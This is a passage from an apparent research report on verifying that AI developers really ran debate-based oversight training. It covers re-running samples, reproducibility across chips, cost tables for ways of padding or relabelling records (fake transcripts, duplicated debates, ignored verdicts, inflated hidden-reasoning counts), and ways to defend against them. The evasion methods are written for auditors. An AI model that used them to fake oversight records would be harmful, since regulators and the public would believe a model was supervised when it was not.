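The same idea gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. By definition, 10% of unseen texts fall in the lowest tenth of jumps for unseen text. If only 2% of the claimed training texts fall in that range, the developer could have skipped at most about 20% of them. Together with a fixed data order and seed, tests of this kind can add as little as 1.3% to training compute.

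These experiments used models learning to predict text. Debate training would need a different version of the test, because reinforcement learning makes winning arguments more likely and losing ones less likely. A verifier would have to check whether the gap in likelihood between the two groups had grown, and the small updates might make that change hard to detect.

### When the same calculation gives different answers

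Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. On a GPU, that order can depend on how many other requests are running at the time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

One way to remove the variation is to use inference software that fixes the order of operations and the random seed, as *EigenAI* (2026) describes. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, the prompts, scores and output tokens matched exactly. Between an A100 and an H100, the scores differed by about one part in ten million, so the verifier needs the same type of chip as the developer.

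Where an exact match isn't practical, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a developer can hide cheating within that tolerance. Token-DiFR worked well across different chips for two of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. On the third, a mixture-of-experts model, ordinary differences between chips made the simplest form of the check miss a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. The same check detected the change when the verifier used the same kind of hardware as the developer. Ong and colleagues also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference.

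A verifier who re-runs training updates with slightly different software might get a very different model, even if the developer's record is honest. In tests before the INTELLECT-2 run, switching on an optional compiler made training collapse, probably because of one faulty routine. The developer should therefore save the exact software along with the weights.

Developers have their own reasons to solve part of this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that speeding up rollouts can in effect change which model writes the text, while the update formula still assumes it is the model being trained. It recommends different tests for different speedup methods. A method that is safe by construction only has to be faster, but one meant to be exact must also produce identical outputs, and one that allows small errors must pass a further check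 as well. A developer that routinely runs these tests already has much of what a verifier would need.

### Training data that doesn't exist in advance

Choi and colleagues protect uniqueness by requiring the developer to fix its data order and initial seed before training. Otherwise, a forger could choose or reorder the data to steer the weights towards a model it already has. In debate training, the current model writes the data at every step, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance.

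But a developer can commit to everything that produces the data: the starting weights, the list of prompts, the reward code and a rule for generating seeds. After each step, the verifier could add a fresh random number to the next seed, so that the developer couldn't prepare later debates in advance. The Token-DiFR results show that the weights and seed almost completely determine what the model writes, so a forger would have little room to choose arguments that push the weights where they want.

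Two ordinary features of reinforcement learning give a developer more room to depart from the training it claims to have done. First, training software often discards rollouts. INTELLECT-2, for example, kept generating answers until it had a full batch in which rewards differed within each group. A developer free to choose which debates to keep might use that choice to steer what the model learns, so the record should include the discarded debates and the rule for discarding them. Second, many systems train on text generated by slightly older weights, which were two or more steps old in INTELLECT-2. The record must therefore identify the version of the weights used to generate each transcript.

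The verifier also needs to check the starting weights. A post-training run begins with a trained model, so a developer could do most of the post-training with ordinary rewards, call the result its starting point and add a short debate stage, and every re-run would still succeed. The verifier can limit this risk by getting the fingerprint of the starting model before the claimed training begins and asking how the developer made that model.

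These measures make forgery harder, but nobody has proved that they make it infeasible. Baker and colleagues write that researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution.

### Keeping the model and transcripts confidential

The verifier needs the weights, prompts and training code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that everyone trusts to keep them safe. A cryptographic proof could in theory show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but Ong and colleagues cite a system that takes 986 seconds to produce a proof for each token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 6,000-token debate would take 68 days.

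The usual proposal for rival governments is to re-run the work in a data centre that both trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip. The processor could confirm facts about a training run without revealing the details, but the paper says early versions may have to compromise on security.

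Re-running samples is easier when the check is between a developer and its auditor, because the auditor can work at the developer's site, on machines with no outside connection, and publish only the number of checks and failures. If the developer saved the training state at every step, re-running the whole sample in the examples above would take about 100 chip-hours, so a few servers would be enough. The main technical requirement is that the auditor controls those servers, because otherwise the developer could fake results that match its records.

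### Expert judgements

Nobody can re-run a human expert's judgments, because an expert who compares the same pair of answers again may remember the first decision or change their mind for good reasons.

The verifier can repeat every step after the judgement, though. It can retrain the reward model on the recorded comparisons and check that the weights are nearly the same. This takes about 110 chip-hours for the 50,000 comparisons in the earlier example. The verifier can then check the reward model's scores and the weight updates in the same way as for debate. This would show that the recorded judgements shaped the model, but not that experts made them.

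To test that, the verifier could pay independent experts to judge a random sample of the comparisons again. Honest experts sometimes disagree, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that the original work was careless. Suppose that two experts agree on 80% of comparisons, and that an expert and a careless labeller agree on 60%. If careless labellers did all the work, the verifier could detect this with about 54 repeated comparisons, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. At $50 each, these would cost $2,700. If careless labellers did only a tenth of the work, agreement would fall from 80% to 78%, and the verifier would need about 4,500 comparisons, at a cost of $225,000. For computations that repeat exactly, 29 checks are enough to detect that a tenth of the records are false, with the same 5% chance of missing it.

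If the developer replaced its experts with an AI model that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, no number of repeated judgements would reveal the substitution. The verifier would have to rely on payroll records, login times and interviews with the experts.

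## How the records could be padded and what padding costs

Running the million short debates in the earlier estimate would cost a developer about $22,000 in chip time, but a developer could skip them and still produce records of them. Padding means making the records show more oversight work than was done, or more than affected the model. Some kinds of padding cost nothing, but a simple check exposes them. Padding that would pass nearly every check costs a large part of what honest debates would.

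### What can be false in a padded record

The simplest way to pad the ledger is to record work that was never done. The developer could list a debate job for hours when the chips were idle, or claim more debates than it ran. If someone asks for the transcripts, the developer could use a small model that needs little compute to write text that looks like debate.

A developer can also run real computation that serves no purpose, such as arithmetic whose results the software throws away. The developer then has genuine invoices, scheduler logs and power readings for the hours it claims.

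Repeated or predictable work can inflate a record too, if the developer counts it in full. A developer might run 100,000 debates, list each one ten times and claim a million. It might also claim the full compute for generating text that it could produce with less.

Finally, a developer can run real debates but train the released model on some other reward. Most of the evidence is then true, and only the claim that the verdicts affected the weights is false.

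Relabelling differs from all of these because the developer wanted the work for its own sake and only gave it the wrong name.

### The problem of inflated compute use

A verifier who re-runs a program and gets the recorded outputs doesn't know that the program used as much compute as the developer declared. Baker and colleagues call this problem inflated compute use, describe three forms of it, and suggest a countermeasure for each.

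A developer may pad its records with duplicates by claiming to have run the same job, or nearly the same job, more often than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates and requiring them to be rare. Re-running a random sample is a poor way to find them, because every copy of a real debate reproduces correctly. If 100,000 debates each appear ten times in a list of a million, a sample of 299 has about a one-in-three chance of including two copies of the same debate, and a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance. Comparing digital fingerprints across the whole list would find every exact copy using almost no compute.

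Near-copies are harder to judge because honest debate training produces many of them, for example when several debates share one solution. The verifier would need to know how the developer sampled its debates and should count distinct solutions, critiques and verdicts separately.

**Predictable outputs.** A developer may declare inference whose outputs it can predict with less compute than running the model takes, especially if it designed the model to allow this. The suggested countermeasure is to require reproducible activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers), which a shortcut that predicts only the final words wouldn't produce.

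Like TOPLOC's records, this countermeasure forces the developer to run the declared model over the text, but not to generate the text with it. Processing the debaters' 6 billion tokens in single passes at 30% utilisation takes about 1,100 chip-hours, while generating them takes 3,300. The countermeasure therefore protects a claim about FLOP much better than a claim about chip-hours.

Cryptographic proofs may not solve this problem. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a specially made "hollow" model passed proofs of inference cheaply.

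**Unused code.** A developer may submit code containing useless computations and never run them. A verifier who counts operations from the code will then overestimate how many the developer ran. Baker and colleagues suggest having a compiler and an AI model search the code for such computations, as well as checks against scaling laws, which relate training compute to model performance. They think this is the hardest of the three forms of padding to counter.

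Padding would be even harder to find in debate training, because even unpadded reinforcement learning includes a lot of computation that doesn't affect the weights. Evon's software, for instance, discarded many of the rollouts it generated, and a tool that flagged all such computation would flag those too. Scaling laws may not help much either. Baker and colleagues warn that they are imprecise and may hold only in a limited domain, and fitting one for debate training would probably take many more runs than anyone has published.

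Two of their other suggestions could help. A developer could submit a simply structured version of its code for inspection and a version that runs at the original speed for counting operations. If both gave the same results but the simple one needed far fewer operations, the developer would have to explain the difference. The verifier could also store the code securely and re-examine it when better tools exist, which might deter a developer that expected to evade detection by today's tools.

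A developer should claim a number of debates of a stated length, by stated models, and give the compute only as supporting detail. This may be the easiest defence against padding, because unused code inflates a count of operations but not a count of debates that the verifier can sample and re-run.

### A price for each kind

The table uses the earlier estimate for a million debates, at $3 per chip-hour. "Extra" means beyond what the developer would have used anyway. Where the verdicts have no effect, we assume the developer wanted the ordinary weight updates anyway.

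| What the developer does | Extra chip-hours | Cost | Records it would pass | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists debates with no work behind them | 0 | $0 | Ledger totals, job names | Request for transcripts; outside meter on the named chips |
| Does the same, with transcripts by a model a tenth of the size | 330 | $1,000 | Ledger totals, transcript counts | Regenerating sampled text with the declared model |
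| Relabels ordinary reinforcement learning | 0 | $0 | Invoices, scheduler logs, telemetry, power | Reading the reward code; recomputing verdicts |
| Declares unused code that never ran | 0 | $0 | Operation counts taken from the code | Code validation; energy readings, if the gap is large |
| Runs purposeless computation | 7,200 | $22,000 | Invoices, scheduler logs, total power | Request for transcripts; re-running a sample |
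| Runs 100,000 debates and lists each ten times | 720 | $2,200 | Re-runs of individual debates | Comparing fingerprints across the whole list |
| Runs real debates but ignores the verdicts | 3,900 | $12,000 | Invoices, telemetry, power, transcripts, re-runs of debates and verdicts | Re-running the weight updates |
| Trains on debates honestly | Up to 7,200 | Up to $22,000 | All | None |

Running purposeless computation is a poor way to pad the records, because it costs as much as honest training and anyone who asks to read a debate will discover it. Relabelling is much more attractive, since it is free and consistent with every physical measurement.

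Idle chips make both purposeless computation and honest debates cheaper to run. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example had 792,800 idle chip-hours in a month, 110 times the 7,200 that the debates needed. If each busy chip draws 600 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that as in the Olmo run, 7,200 chip-hours use about 9,000 kWh. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity costs about $900 for either padding or real debates.

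When every chip is busy, padding that occupies chips displaces other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In this model, extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Padding that occupies chips takes compute from the same two uses but produces no knowledge about safety.

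Gan's model can also be used to estimate the harm if a regulator believes padded records. In one simulation, moving compute from serving customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when new capabilities arrive. If the developer used that compute for padding instead, the regulator would expect 51%, but the actual probability would stay near 75%. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including that more safety compute reduces risk, but they show that the harm from padding could far exceed the money it saves the developer.

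### When cheating would pay

Let $C$ be the compute cost of honest oversight and $K$ its other costs, such as expert time, delay or a less capable product. Let $S$ be the cost of the cheapest false record that passes the checks, $p$ the chance of exposure and $L$ the loss if that happens. Cheating pays if

$$C + K - S > pL$$

With weak checks, $S$ is close to zero and the developer saves all of $C$ and $K$. Checks that force a cheating developer to run real debates bring $S$ closer to $C$. When the two are nearly equal, cheating saves almost no compute and is worthwhile only if $K$ exceeds $pL$.

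For short debates, saving compute is hardly a motive to cheat. Suppose exposure would cost the developer $10 million in fines and lost contracts. Cheating to save $22,000 would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below 0.22%. A company with a computing bill of $760 million a week, which is You's estimate for Anthropic, spends $22,000 in about 17 seconds.

A developer could also cheat on only part of the work. Dean and Larsen worry about companies that skip a safeguard on some of their compute and then misreport that compute. A developer that faked a tenth of its million debates would save about $2,200, but re-running a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of finding a false record. If it faked only 1%, the same 29 checks would catch it about a quarter of the time. With $10 million at stake, the developer would face an expected loss of $2.5 million to save about $220.

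Saving money on expert time is a much stronger motive to cheat. In the earlier example, 50,000 expert comparisons cost $2.5 million. If an AI model made the comparisons instead, reading 4,000 tokens and writing 1,000 for each, the labelling would take about 140 chip-hours and cost $420. If the cheat would lose $10 million when exposed, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 25% to deter this substitution. Compute checks hardly change this calculation, because even a perfect check would only force the cheat to spend a few hundred dollars on chip time.

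A developer might also cheat to avoid delay. In Google DeepMind's experiments, debate training took more steps than training without a critic. A developer in a hurry could train with ordinary rewards while running the debates on other chips for show. Checking the transcripts and verdicts wouldn't remove the time advantage, but re-running the weight updates would, because the record would pass only if a model had actually gone through the slower training.

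The effect on the product could either discourage or encourage cheating. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen problems stayed near its peak with debate, but declined as training continued when the judge worked without a critic. If that also holds for large commercial models, a developer might prefer the honest method even if nobody checked. It would have more reason to cheat if the judge penalised something that customers like, such as flattery.

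### Cheaper debates that are still debates

A developer forced to run real debates could still run poor ones, with smaller debaters, shorter debates or a weaker judge. The argument above fails if such debates satisfy the verifier for much less money. The table shows the original estimate with each of these three inputs changed separately, then with all three changed together. In every row, the 100-billion-parameter model still trains on the transcripts.

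| Version of the million debates | Chip-hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 7,200 | |
| Debaters with 10 billion parameters | 4,200 | $9,000 |
| Debates a tenth as long | 1,100 | $18,000 |
| Judge with 1 billion parameters | 6,700 | $1,500 |
| All three | 410 | $20,000 |

Cheaper debates can therefore reduce the compute cost by about 94%. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the developer promised.

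**Smaller debaters.** A developer could use a smaller model to generate the debates. If it said that the released model had argued with copies of itself, the claim would be false, and regenerating a sample of the text should reveal that. If it said only that it had trained the released model on debates, the claim would be true, but that model would be learning from another model's arguments, which may do less to correct its own mistakes.

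**Shorter debates.** Debate length is a poor test of honesty, because short debates can be part of the real method. Kenton and colleagues studied the training dynamics of a version with a 100-word limit on the critic, and Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave a judge most of the benefit of debate. A verifier could set a minimum length, but that might only encourage developers to make their models wordier.

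**A weaker judge.** A judge is a problem if its verdicts are almost random. Small size alone isn't suspicious, because debate is supposed to help a weak judge supervise a stronger model. A verifier could test the judge on problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts are always right and 0 if they are no better than chance. Before training starts, a developer could commit to a minimum score, measured with and without the critiques.

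Reward records alone wouldn't reveal that the debates had become an empty exercise. Kenton and colleagues point out that when two copies of a model compete, both can improve while their win rates stay level. Flat rewards could therefore mean that both sides are learning steadily or that neither is learning. Reading a sample of critiques would help, since a critic that never found a real mistake would be easy to notice.

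The savings are small for short debates but grow with length. Generating a million debates of a million tokens each and training on them would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $3.3 million, not counting the judge. Making the debates a tenth as long would save about $3 million, which is more than the experts cost in the other example. A developer that claims to oversee long tasks by debate should therefore have to specify the debaters, the length and the judge especially carefully.

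### Usage figures that became targets

No public case involves a developer padding records of oversight work. But companies have recently had trouble with staff who inflated their use of AI, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

Amazon told its developers that more than 80% of them should use AI every week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relies on Financial Times reporting, some staff then set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Roytburg (2026) adds in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that Amazon had said token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected managers were watching the counts anyway. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that Amazon later closed one such leaderboard after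 its AI costs rose without a matching gain for the business.

An employee at Meta made a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers. Roytburg reports that it recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At Anthropic's list prices, this would cost $900 million. According to *'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend*, an article in the programming newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Meta may have paid $100 million or more after discounts, much of it for pointless use. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the use was pointless, and one Meta engineer suspected that management just wanted people to use AI more. By July 2026 the fad was fading because of its cost, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026).

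Evidence of people keeping chips busy for appearances is weaker. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports, citing a person who saw an internal memo, that Elon Musk's xAI was achieving about 11% model utilisation on its roughly 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company said most competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a summary that credits The Information, adds that some teams reran finished tests to improve their usage figures. The summary is unsigned and is not enough to establish that this happened.

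The utilisation figures still matter when checking for padding, because extra chip-hours could come from inefficiency rather than padding. The weight updates for a million debates take 3,300 chip-hours at 30% utilisation, but 9,100 at 11%.

The comparison with tokenmaxxing is imperfect. Amazon's and Meta's staff didn't pay for the tokens they wasted, whereas a developer pays for its own chips. The leaderboards also had no auditor asking what the tokens were for, so these cases show that people will inflate an unchecked number, but not that the inflated number would pass an audit.

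The comparison to a programmer on a leaderboard fits better inside a developer. If executives announce a target for debate training, the team that has to meet it may control the job labels without paying for the chips. Dean and Larsen warn that staff could deceive their own company's leadership, so an auditor should not assume the records are accurate just because the executives are sincere.

Meta's total also shows how much real inference a large company could relabel. The million debates contain 14 billion generated tokens, including the verdicts. Meta's staff used that many tokens in about ten minutes, although their total probably includes input tokens as well as generated ones.

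### Is padding too easy for records to matter?

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to think so. AI companies charge by the token, including for reasoning that customers never see, so a dishonest company could bill for text its model never wrote. Hoque and colleagues tested three published methods for auditing such bills. Unlike most research on compute verification, their study deals with over-reporting, which is also the main concern with a debate claim.

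| What the auditor checks | Average or total inflation that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| Whether the reasoning that the company submits fits the answer in meaning | Up to 1,469% |
| Whether the count matches a predicted length, using data from the company | 247% |
| Whether reported counts fit the visible reasoning, taken over many requests | 51% |

In the worst case, a bill that should be $100 could become $1,569. If debate records could be padded by the same factor, a developer could claim a million debates after running about 64,000, which would take only 460 chip-hours.

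Hoque and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. Each audit checks something related to the token count, not the count itself, and the company controls the evidence and can often test its false report before submitting it. A debate verifier who counted only the transcripts the developer supplied would have both problems. Private reasoning would be especially easy to pad, since it makes up two-thirds of the debaters' tokens in the earlier estimate and the judge never sees it.

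A sceptic can go further and argue that, even if a verifier proved that every debate took place, the developer might have spent $12,000 on them and ignored the verdicts. On this view, the public can learn very little from compute records about how a company trained its model, and a company that published them might gain trust it hadn't earned.

The best defence against padding is to compare the records with evidence from several independent sources. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A company's auditor won't have national intelligence, but could have several of the other layers. The developer's invented debates would have to match the cloud provider's bills, the power readings, the engineers' memories and the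 fingerprints the auditor received during training.

The independence of the records matters more than their number. If three unrelated checks would each miss a false record half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight. But if one person could alter the evidence for all three, the chance that they all miss it might still be one in two. Scheduler logs, job names, chip telemetry and transcripts may all come from the same developer's software, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement between any of them and an outsider's record.

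Lying is also harder when the developer must commit to its records before it knows how they will be checked, because it can't tailor them to the check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the verifier collect evidence through network taps, have the records fixed in advance and only later choose random samples to examine. Tests by Hoque and colleagues give some support for this approach. The share of fabricated passages that passed fell from 73% to at most 28% when the auditor chose its scoring method after the company had committed to its records.

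They also caution that a tamper-resistant token count wouldn't be enough for hidden reasoning, because a company could feed invented text through the counter. The count has to be tied to the computation that produced the text, for example by having a third party re-run that computation. Their results cover three auditing methods and don't show that a robust method is impossible. A debate verifier may also have access to the model, code and seeds, which the auditors in their study lacked.

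The reply works well against debates that never happened, but less well when the developer did real training and changed only the reward, because most of the independent sources would then be accurate. For example, sending 200 gigabytes of new weights at each of 1,000 steps produces 200 terabytes of network traffic, whether or not there were debates. The arguments sent to the judge add only about 2 billion tokens, or roughly 8 gigabytes of text. A network tap that measured only the volume of traffic would probably not reveal that the arguments were missing, so the verifier would have to analyse the contents.
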